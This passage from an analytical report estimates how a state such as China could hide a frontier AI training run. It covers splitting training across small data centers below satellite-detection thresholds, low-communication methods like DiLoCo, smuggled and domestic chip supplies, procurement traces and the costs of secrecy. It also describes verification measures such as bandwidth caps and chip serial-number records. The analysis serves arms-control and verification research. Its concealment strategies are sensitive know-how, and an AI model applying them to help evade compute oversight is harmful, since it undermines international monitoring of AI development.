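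The strongest public sign would be several rivals giving up computing capacity for the same job. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have no obvious commercial reason to lend chips and engineers to one site at the same time, especially while their own customers are waiting. Unexplained capacity losses at all three, combined with staff moving to one location, would be hard to explain as normal business. But this pattern appears only if the state collects chips that companies already have. If it reserves a new cluster from a single supplier, as it plausibly could for the small case, outsiders would see one company training one large model. To learn that the state was behind it, they would probably need an order, a contract, an intercepted message or an account from someone who had worked on the training.

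## Spreading the training across many sites

A tunnel, a smelter or a commercial campus puts all the chips in one place, so one discovery exposes the whole run. The state could instead divide the run among many data centers, each too small to attract attention, and connect them by fiber. But data that normally travels a few meters between racks would then have to travel between cities.

### Why the chips exchange data

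A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate changes to all the parameters, called *gradients*, that would help the model predict the text better. To save time, the operator keeps several copies of the model and gives each a different part of the batch, which is called *data parallelism*. Each copy therefore produces different gradients. In synchronous training, the chips average the gradients from all the copies and apply the same change to every copy before the next step begins. Without the averaging, the copies would gradually become different models.

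A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy also has to be spread over many chips. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, compares what each way of dividing the work requires from the network. *Tensor parallelism* splits single calculations between chips and needs a response within microseconds. Light travels only about 200 meters through fiber in a microsecond, so this traffic has to stay inside one building, and in practice inside one server. *Pipeline parallelism* gives different layers of the model to different groups of chips, which pass on a few gigabytes of intermediate results at a time. It needs only tens of gigabits per second. Data parallelism needs hundreds of gigabits per second for a cluster of about a thousand chips.

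The Nanjing team would therefore send only pipeline traffic between cities. Most Western work on training across distant sites uses data parallelism instead, because each site can then hold a complete model and doesn't need data from the others until the end of a step.

### What a link between cities would have to carry

Suppose the model has 1 trillion parameters and the sites divide the work by data. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 2 TB. Each site sends out its own and receives the average, so about 4 TB passes through its connection in every exchange. If a step takes 10 seconds, the connection has to carry

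4 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 3.2 Tbit/s.

Ten seconds is realistic for the small case. In that time, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 67 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is close to the largest batches DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which were 63 million tokens according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

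A dedicated fiber could easily carry 3.2 Tbit/s, though no ordinary internet connection could. According to Epoch AI, standard equipment sends 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s through one pair of fibers, or 51 Tbit/s in each direction. The exchange would use two of those channels each way, assuming the data moves while the chips continue to calculate. If the chips had to stop and wait, and the operator accepted a delay of only 5%, the same 4 TB would have to move in half a second. That would require 64 Tbit/s across both directions, which one fiber pair could still carry.

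Many recent models would need more bandwidth because they use only some of their parameters for each token, so they finish a batch sooner but have just as many gradients to exchange. If a model used one parameter in 18, as in Epoch AI's example, the same batch would take about half a second and the steady exchange would need 58 Tbit/s.

Distance adds little to this. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 km of fiber, so a round trip takes 0.2% of a 10-second step. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. He points out that chips update each other several times a second, that every connection along the way adds a delay, and that servers have to wait while huge amounts of data pass through cables with limited bandwidth. The delay is a decisive problem for tensor parallelism, but it matters much less when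 sites exchange gradients once every several seconds. The bandwidth problem grows with the size of the model, but an operator can solve it by paying for more fiber.

Epoch AI tested whether a frontier training run needs a single campus by planning one across 23 data centers. The run would use 10 GW, nearly eight times the power of the large case on H100s. The sites would be near American gas power stations with spare capacity, joined by a 4,800 km network. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about 5 seconds. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the links between neighboring sites would carry 6,000 Tbit/s, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost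 of building the data centers.

Companies already train across several sites on a smaller scale. OpenAI confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, according to notes by Glenn Lockwood. The notes also describe a Microsoft network that can carry 400 Tbit/s between regions. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading fiber between sites about 15 and 50 miles apart in Iowa and Nebraska. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

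Training on one campus is convenient but not required. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses, because every long link adds a possible point of failure and a divided run is harder to schedule and restart. A future training method might also need much more communication between sites. A company that can get enough power in one place has little reason to accept these drawbacks, but a state that wants to hide the run has a reason to accept them.

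New fiber would be affordable. At Epoch AI's price of about $60,000 per kilometer, 2,000 km would cost $120 million, or 5% of the small case's chip bill. China would probably have to lay very little, since its telecom operators already have national networks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a similar option in the United States, where large cloud companies could use *dark fiber*, unused cable already in the ground.

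### Exchanging results less often

If dedicated fiber is unavailable or its traffic would attract attention, the sites can exchange results less often. This is called *low-communication training*, and the best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo to federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that has to stay on many separate consumer devices.

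All sites start with the same parameters, θ_old, and each has its own share of the training text. A site trains alone for H ordinary steps, called *inner steps*, and arrives at new parameters, θ_m. It then subtracts these from the old ones, and the difference sums up everything its copy learned in the meantime. With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m).

The *outer update* treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to change the shared model:

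θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ).

Every site receives θ_new and starts another round. If the outer update only subtracted Δ, the result would be the average of the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues found that the outer update works much better with momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one.

With 100 inner steps of 10 seconds each, the sites training the trillion-parameter model need to exchange data only every 1,000 seconds, which cuts the average traffic per site from 3.2 Tbit/s to 32 Gbit/s. But each exchange still moves the same 4 TB, which would take another 1,000 seconds over a 32 Gbit/s connection. If the chips waited for it to finish, they would be idle half the time.

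A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, largely removes the wait. It divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them one after another while training continues. It also sends the differences as 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined saving at about a hundredfold compared with an exchange at every step.

### How much quality is lost

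DiLoCo does not produce exactly the same model as ordinary training, because each site's copy changes in its own way before the copies are averaged. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. The number of sites had a larger effect. In later work on how the method scales, going from one group of chips to eight hurt the model as much as losing a third of the computing, so a divided run would need 1.5 times as much computing for the same result. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 groups and estimates a factor of 6, or another factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in the number of groups.

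Google's newest results, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), are better. Eight groups matched a standard cluster in training models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In the longest run, on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for standard training, which used about 100 times the bandwidth. The groups exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, more often than in the original DiLoCo experiments. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would need about 133 Gbit/s per site before any compression.

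The method also stops one failure from halting the whole run. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for the others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard cluster. However, the simulation assumed that every chip fails once a year. Meta had one interruption per 5.8 chip-years while training Llama 3. At that rate, the standard cluster would do useful work roughly 85% of the time, so splitting the run would gain much less.

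*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with an approximate one, which reduces waiting and handles broken connections better. Models trained this way learn about as well as those trained with DiLoCo, or nearly as well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, from July, still treats the quality lost in averaging as DiLoCo's main drawback.

All of this is far below frontier scale. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Its groups worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they were idle 16% of the time. The finished model was about as capable as others with a similar amount of training. The largest run of this kind that Epoch AI counted by the end of 2025 used ten times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and the small case would use 500 times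 as much as that run. Google's 5-billion-parameter model used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the small case, on a few thousand chips at most.

Epoch AI thinks the known techniques could work at frontier scale, and the Google team reports that its method compares better with standard training as models grow. Both may be right, but nobody has publicly demonstrated these techniques on a model anywhere near a trillion parameters. A Chinese planner with good fiber could avoid relying on them by exchanging gradients at every step.

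### What China has shown

In December 2025, several outlets reported that China had linked computers across 2,000 km with almost no loss of efficiency. The reports described the Future Network Test Facility (CENI), a research network with 55,000 km of fiber that reaches 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by a data center services company, attributes to Chinese media the claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center.

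Liu Yunjie, the project's leader, makes a narrower claim in China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). He says that training a model with on the order of 100 billion parameters takes over 500,000 rounds, and that each round takes about 16 seconds on the network, which comes to about 93 days in total. He gives no efficiency figure and does not say how many chips were involved, how far apart they were or whether anyone completed such a run. The round time alone can't confirm the 98% figure, because a single data center might need 15.7 seconds for the same round, which would fit that figure, or only 5. Introl adds that each round would take over 20 seconds longer without the network's special features, but that compares the network with a worse one, not with a single site.

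The facility's other headline result is easier to check. It moved 72 TB of telescope data from Guizhou to Hubei in 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the "traditional Internet". Moving that much data in 1.6 hours requires 100 Gbit/s, which is good but ordinary for a research network. The 699-day comparison assumes a speed of 9.5 Mbit/s, slower than many home connections.

China Mobile has claimed a similar speed over a longer distance, 70 Gbit/s over 5,000 km (China Electronics News, 2025). Either connection could carry the 32 Gbit/s that the trillion-parameter model needs with 100 inner steps. Neither comes close to 3.2 Tbit/s, but both were tests of single connections, and the country's main fiber routes can carry far more.

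The white paper by Zhou and colleagues gives the most candid account of Chinese practice up to August 2025. The three big telecom operators had run training trials within cities, between cities hundreds of kilometers apart, and over about 1,000 km. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had worked with China Telecom and China Unicom on a run that spanned 1,500 km and used different types of chips. Zhou and colleagues complain that the people who ran these trials disclosed very few details. They also write that developers of large general models prefer to use identical chips in the same city, and use no more than three centers to keep the system manageable.

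According to the white paper, none of the trials had joined centers with different owners, and engineers had set up nearly all the trials by hand. The lack of trials across owners matters especially for a pooled run, because each owner has its own network layout, management software and way of running jobs, and these can conflict. The state could order the owners to cooperate, but its engineers would still have to make the systems work together. The Nanjing team is working on this problem for much smaller jobs, in which a company adapts an existing model on a few dozen chips.

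There is also an open economic reason for the research. The white paper describes China's supply of advanced chips as scarce, mixed and scattered, because export controls limit imports, domestic makers follow different designs and local governments have each built their own centers. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends large-scale cooperation between computing centers to overcome shortages at single sites. Heavy traffic between AI centers in different provinces would therefore fit public policy and not in itself suggest a secret project.

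### Mixing different chips

The large case would probably need chips from several makers, and those chips would differ in speed, memory, connections and software. In a synchronous run, the faster chips sit idle until the slowest finish, unless the operator divides the work to match their speeds.

Separate sites make it easier to mix chip types, because each site can use one type and only has to send its results in a common format. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its own chips. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of variation. When every group had to wait for all the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The more flexible method raised that to 100%, and the model scored about the same. But when the central program did not wait at all for slower groups, the average score on image tests fell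 from 37.6 to 25.7.

That experiment used one company's chips and common software. Huawei and Nvidia chips would be harder to combine, since small differences in how they round numbers could add up over a long training run. The Shanghai trial suggests that mixing is possible, but no figures for speed and quality have been published, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

### The number of sites

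Satellite detection becomes much less reliable below about 10 MW, so that is a natural upper limit for each site. On H100s, the small case would need 14 sites of about 9 MW, and the large case over 130. The table also shows how much computing a DiLoCo run would need if Epoch AI's extrapolation holds, as a multiple of what a single site would need for the same result.

| Hardware | Small case: sites | Small case: computing needed | Large case: sites | Large case: computing needed |
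|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 14 | 1.7× | over 130 | 2.6× |
| Ascend 910C and 910B | 22 | 1.8× | over 210 | 2.8× |
| Ascend 950DT (projected) | 37 | 2.0× | over 360 | 3.2× |

A factor of 1.7 is an efficiency loss of about 40%, which would reduce the small case from 3 × 10²⁶ to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP. Google's results with eight groups suggest the real loss could be much smaller. If the sites exchanged gradients at every step over good fiber, the loss should be around 5% or less. The Ascend rows leave out cooling power, so the real number of sites would be slightly higher.

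Existing Chinese AI centers are about the right size. The operating centers with known capacities average 3,700 H100-equivalents, and 27 of them would make up the small case. If the state used centers like these, the chips could stay where they are, and each site would have an ordinary commercial purpose. Even by the H100 count, the large case would need more sites than the 106 operating centers that Strider and SCSP found. The state would have to take over most of the country's AI centers or build a second set.

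Even smaller sites, with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, would no longer stand out by their cooling, but the small case would need 100 of them and the large case 1,000. Epoch AI notes that a run on over 1,000 sites would need different methods to handle bandwidth and delays, and that such tiny data centers offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them". Koopmanschap and Barten say low-bandwidth training is one of the trends that will make limits on computing harder to enforce, because a large run will fit into smaller facilities.

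### What many small sites cost

Even a small site needs guards, electricians and technicians around the clock. If each site needs at least 30 people, 14 sites need at least 420 and 130 sites need at least 3,900. Most of them could work without knowing about the run, as under commercial cover, but every site would need a few engineers who understood the run. Such engineers are scarce, and a single campus can share them among all its halls.

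Spreading the chips across many sites also requires more spare servers. At Llama 3's rate, 100,000 chips would have about 330 interruptions a week. If each one used up a spare server, a single site that restocks weekly would need about 390 spares on hand to cover a bad week. Fourteen sites would need about 540 in total, because each would have to cover its own bad weeks. At $200,000 per eight-chip server, the extra 150 would cost $30 million, or a little over 1% of the chip bill. The real cost would be lower, because many interruptions don't require a new server.

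Idle time could be a larger loss. In a synchronous run, a cut cable or power failure at one site stops all the others until the operator restarts without that site. A run across fourteen sites depends on fourteen power supplies and at least thirteen long links. DiLoCo-style methods avoid most of these stoppages but may produce a somewhat worse model.

Fiber traffic between sites could expose the effort, a risk that a single campus avoids. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume, timing or destinations. A synchronous run would send terabits per second between the same group of sites day and night for three months. Telecom engineers would see it, and so would a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the operators' systems. Low-communication training would reduce the traffic to 32 Gbit/s per site, which could pass for a cloud company copying its data, but the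 pattern of connections would still be visible.

Those connections also make the sites depend on each other, unlike Bitcoin mines. Anyone who discovered one site could see from its records where it had sent data. Each added site is one more place where somebody might notice something unusual.

The possibility of splitting a run also helps explain why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers. They warn that one large run could be spread across data centers with only about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

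### Reinforcement learning and everyday use

All of this concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then improve the model with *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing can go into producing the attempts, and the chips producing them don't have to exchange anything with each other. They need a recent copy of the model, and they send back text.

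The copy of the model that produces the attempts can be slightly out of date. Epoch AI reports that it is often two to five updates behind the newest version, so the machines can keep working while a new version is being sent to them. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this method to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model using over 800 groups of machines. The machines that produced the attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Its successor, INTELLECT-3, was a larger run in a single cluster, so it doesn't show that the method works across many sites at that size.

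With the same four-to-one split, the small case would need only 20,000 H100-equivalents for the updates, and the other 80,000 could be almost anywhere. If each site received a fresh 2 TB copy of the model every ten minutes, it would need 27 Gbit/s of download bandwidth and would send very little back. China's H20 chips, which are poor at pretraining, would suit the work at these sites well. The state could also skip pretraining by starting from one of the strong models that Chinese companies have already released. That would limit how far the result could differ from what everyone else has, but it would remove the part of the training that is hardest to divide among sites.

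*Inference*, the use of a finished model, is the easiest work to divide because each site holds its own copy and answers requests without the others. Scher and Thiergart want to enforce limits on training by using the fact that inference needs less communication between sites. Inspectors would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second sends only about 3 Mbit/s of text. Training the trillion-parameter model using DiLoCo with 500 inner steps and 4-bit numbers would need about 1.6 Gbit/s. A cap of 100 Mbit/s would leave plenty of room for inference and block that kind of training. It would also slow reinforcement learning, because sending a 2 TB model to a group would take almost two days. But inspectors could impose the cap only on chips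 they had found.

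## Traces left by chips, purchases and staff

A training run needs the same chips, electrical equipment and engineers whether it is hidden in a tunnel, in a smelter or across twenty small data centers. Somebody has to make or import the chips, suppliers have to deliver the equipment, and the engineers have to leave other jobs. These steps leave traces far from the site, in sales records, customs files and people's memories, so an analyst can look for them without knowing where the site is.

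### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). This median estimate is six times what the small case needs and two thirds of what the large case needs.

Epoch AI worked out the number from both ends of the smuggling route. On the export side, it listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and news reports, totaling 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that. American prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations,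 then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added roughly 20% for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a total of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them fairly easily.

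The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). Its estimate is also not fully independent of ChinaTalk's 452,000, because both build on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

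Smuggled chips would be hard to use in a pooled run. Dealers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, so the state would have to collect them from hundreds of private owners. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

Chip purchases also leave records abroad. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege the use of repackaged goods, misleading documents and dummy servers, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, though no court has ruled on the allegations. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, when American monitoring systems picked up suspicious activity. Officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June. They announced a criminal investigation only in November 2026, without any charges, according to Business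 Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Prosecutors were still sending Nvidia subpoenas in the weeks before December, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Sales records let investigators reconstruct old shipments, but a 90-day training run could end long before the investigators finished.

### What it means that a chip is untraced

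Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a million chips is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips are hidden. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide (probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's world total in that unit is about the same). Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million.

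Researchers work out who owns chips mostly from financial figures, and none of them reads serial numbers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. An untraced chip is therefore one that these calculations have not assigned to a buyer. It may be at a small cloud company, a university or a warehouse, or it may have burned out. A million untraced chips spread over thousands of owners would be very different from a million in one cluster.

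Chips that have been traced to a buyer can also be missing. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites were known to be missing because their buyer was known. The ceiling is even less useful for judging a pooled run, which could use chips with known owners. The 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes only to China would alone be enough for the large case.

Better records could narrow the gap. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya writes that factories burn a unique number into each chip, typically recording the chip's wafer and its position on it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips outside China, very probably keeps a list of these numbers. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would reveal nothing about individual chips but would expose any later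 change to the list. Inspectors could then compare the numbers on declared chips with the list and see how many were missing.

Reading a number requires physical access to the circuit board, so the method would work only under an agreement that allowed inspections. It would also leave out the chips that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, makes for Huawei. For those, inspectors would need SMIC's own records, which China could falsify before anyone outside had a copy.

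### Memory sets the limit on Chinese chips

If smuggled chips are scattered and hard to service, Huawei is the obvious source for a pooled run. Its output depends mainly on its supply of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SMIC could make enough processors. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's Ascend line would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would reach 60,000 a month in 2026.

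Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate HBM production, and export controls keep their best products out of China. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. According to The Decoder, that is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which equal between 190,000 and 230,000 H100s at about 0.77 H100-equivalents each. At that rate, CXMT would need about half a year to supply the 130,000 Ascend chips in the small case and four to five years to supply the 1.3 million in the large case.

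Huawei also has stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and it can use slower types. Even with all these sources, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would become the main limit.

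This bottleneck helps foreign analysts check for the large case. If they know roughly how much memory China has, they can estimate how many chips Huawei could have made, and a million missing H100-equivalents would be hard to overlook. The estimate is too imprecise to reveal the small case. ChinaTalk's 90% range for all the computing power that Chinese makers have supplied is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the width of that range is more than five times the size of the small case.

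Official statistics do not narrow the range. They show about twice as much growth in one quarter of 2026 as SemiAnalysis forecasts Chinese memory would support in a whole year. Foreign memory, other chipmakers' products, imports, and chips installed earlier but counted late could explain part of the difference.

### What Chinese buyers put in writing

Parts of the Chinese military buy AI hardware through public tenders. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draw on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the armed forces published over three years. They found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and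 infrared signals with the help of Chinese language models. A July 2024 request was for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

These requests are tiny compared with what a pooled run would need. Even the small case would take more than 6,000 times as many H100s as the laboratory asked for. McFaul and Bresnick say the documents cannot show how much American hardware the military uses. A request doesn't prove that anything arrived, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear in public. The absence of a tender for 100,000 chips is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has ordered them. The documents do suggest that the military gets much of its AI from companies. It asks suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, and McFaul and Bresnick know of no government model better than the commercial ones.

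Universities make similar purchases. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its paper *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* and found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. Buyers often included them in large orders with many products and suppliers, where American regulators would have trouble spotting them. An order for a medical AI platform at Peking University's Health Science Centre combined an export-controlled Nvidia network switch with Dell storage and a Huawei server. Many of the sellers were regional dealers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. CAICT, the research institute of China's industry ministry, bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

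Mixed orders work because each contains few restricted chips. Buying the 100,000 chips in the small case sixteen at a time would take 6,250 orders, each with a dealer, an invoice and a delivery. An institution that needs only a few chips can put up with this, but a planner who needs 100,000 would look for a single large supplier.

### What a central buyer could avoid

A central state buyer could order chips directly from Huawei and keep the contract out of every public database. It could also tell state-owned companies to hand over chips they already have. Neither route involves a foreign seller, a customs declaration or a company that American prosecutors can subpoena. Training only on Chinese chips would take longer and use more power, but it would avoid most of the traces that exposed the smuggling cases.

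The state would still have to buy the power, cooling and networking equipment that the chips need. With today's Ascends, the small case needs about 210 MW for the computers and perhaps 250 MW in total. At typical sizes, that means at least 100 transformers of 2.5 MW each and more than 40 chillers of 5 MW each, or a comparable set of cooling towers. The chips also need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between racks. At an assumed four modules per chip, 130,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about 520,000. The large case would need ten times as much of this equipment.

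Chinese factories make all of this equipment in large numbers, so foreign customs records would show little. An order for about half a million optical modules, worth $260 million at an assumed $500 each, would be large but not unusual in a country building several AI campuses at once. Some of the biggest suppliers are publicly listed and have to report the income, though not necessarily the customer's name.

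How suspicious the orders look depends on where the equipment goes. A cloud company's new campus needs transformers, chillers and optical modules anyway, so commercial cover explains both the purchases and the building. At a smelter, the transformers would look normal, but hundreds of thousands of optical modules would not. At a military tunnel, the state would have to explain all the equipment to the suppliers' drivers and installers. It could send the equipment to an ordinary warehouse first and have soldiers install it, but then it would lose the manufacturers' help with faults.

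### The secret laboratory in Shenzhen

A better-documented Chinese technology project shows how long secrecy can last when many people are involved. Factories print the circuits of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML has never been able to deliver one to China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a usable chip.

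According to Reuters' sources, one former ASML engineer received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, he recognized old colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the team was building, or that it was there. Huawei, which coordinated companies and institutes across the country, kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. Staff on its semiconductor teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week, and those with more sensitive tasks had limited phone access. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying the parts.

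The project stayed secret for a long time. When the story appeared, the government's wider push for chip independence was about six years old, and the prototype had been finished for most of a year. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML employees since at least 2020. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may have meant machines good enough for mass production, which the prototype would not disprove. Foreign intelligence services may also have known more than they said.

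The project became public because people talked to Reuters. Two people with knowledge of it gave the central facts, and others confirmed parts of the story or described Huawei's role. All were anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. Reuters also found supporting evidence in public sources. A team under ASML's former head of light source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. This evidence was consistent with a national goal that China had never hidden, so it gave little reason to suspect a particular laboratory in Shenzhen until insiders described it.

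Hardware can also reveal a project. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a less advanced lithography machine backed by Huawei contained Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, openly told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He gave no date, and the details about Shenzhen still depend on Reuters' sources.

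A pooled run would be easier to keep secret in some ways. The lithography project involved thousands of engineers over several years and depended on people and parts from abroad. A training run might need hundreds of engineers, most of them already in China, for a year or two, and Chinese chips would be enough for the small case. But the lithography project could withstand exposure. Washington already restricted the technology, and Huawei was willing to confirm the general aim less than a year after the leak. A leak by two insiders would do much more harm to a run that broke a treaty.

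### How secrecy slows the work

Secrecy makes recruiting expensive because many AI engineers would want compensation for giving up publications, company shares and a normal private life. The cost is probably not prohibitive, though. When China sought chip experts from abroad, it offered signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. Paying 300 AI engineers $700,000 each would cost the state $210 million, about 8% of the small case's chip bill.

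Outsiders could notice if leading AI researchers disappeared into a secret project. The Shenzhen project favored recently retired engineers, partly because they had fewer professional obligations, and few outsiders would wonder what they were doing. Leading AI researchers tend to be young, and their names appear on papers that foreign analysts read. If thirty of them stopped publishing in the same month, using aliases inside the compound would not hide their absence. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor where AI researchers work, and five would protect whistleblowers.

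A secret team can read the large amount of AI research that other laboratories publish. But it can't easily ask outsiders about its own failures, which matters more with Huawei's chips because fewer people have done very large runs on them. The lithography project's institutes kept filing patents and advertising jobs, which helped them recruit and build on each other's work but left public clues.

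Isolating teams from one another is especially awkward for a training run, because engineers from several organizations have to trace its faults together. Huawei's specialists might have to wait for clearance before seeing a fault, and a technician without a phone can't send a colleague a photograph of it.

No public evidence shows how long this delay would be. The Shenzhen project is behind its official schedule, with people close to it expecting usable chips in 2030 instead of 2028, but Reuters' sources blame the optics more than the secrecy. A rough estimate of the possible cost can start from the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, at which the small case would have about 4,200 interruptions in 90 days. If software or a quick repair dealt with 99% of them, the other 42 would stop the run until engineers found the cause. If secrecy added six hours to each search, the chips would stand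 idle for about 250 extra hours, or more than ten days, wasting about $50 million of computing at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent.

The state could shorten these delays by giving more people security clearance and letting them talk to each other, but each of them would then know enough to expose the run.

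## Estimating the total cost and the chance of discovery

Some costs of secrecy delay the start of a run, such as digging, moving chips and waiting for security clearances. Others slow the run after it has started. One formula covers both:

total time = building delay + run time ÷ efficiency.

The building delay is the time from the decision to the first training step. Run time is how long the job would take in one purpose-built data center. Efficiency is the fraction of useful computing left after all losses, found by multiplying the fractions left after each one. If long links between sites reduce useful computing by 5% and slow repairs under secrecy reduce it by 10%, the efficiency is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 85%. A 90-day run then takes 90 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 106 days.

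Those 16 extra days matter far less than a six-month building delay. If the single-site record keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow by about 5% in 16 days and by about 80% in six months. The table applies the formula to the small case, in months.

| Hiding place | Building delay | Efficiency | Run | Total |
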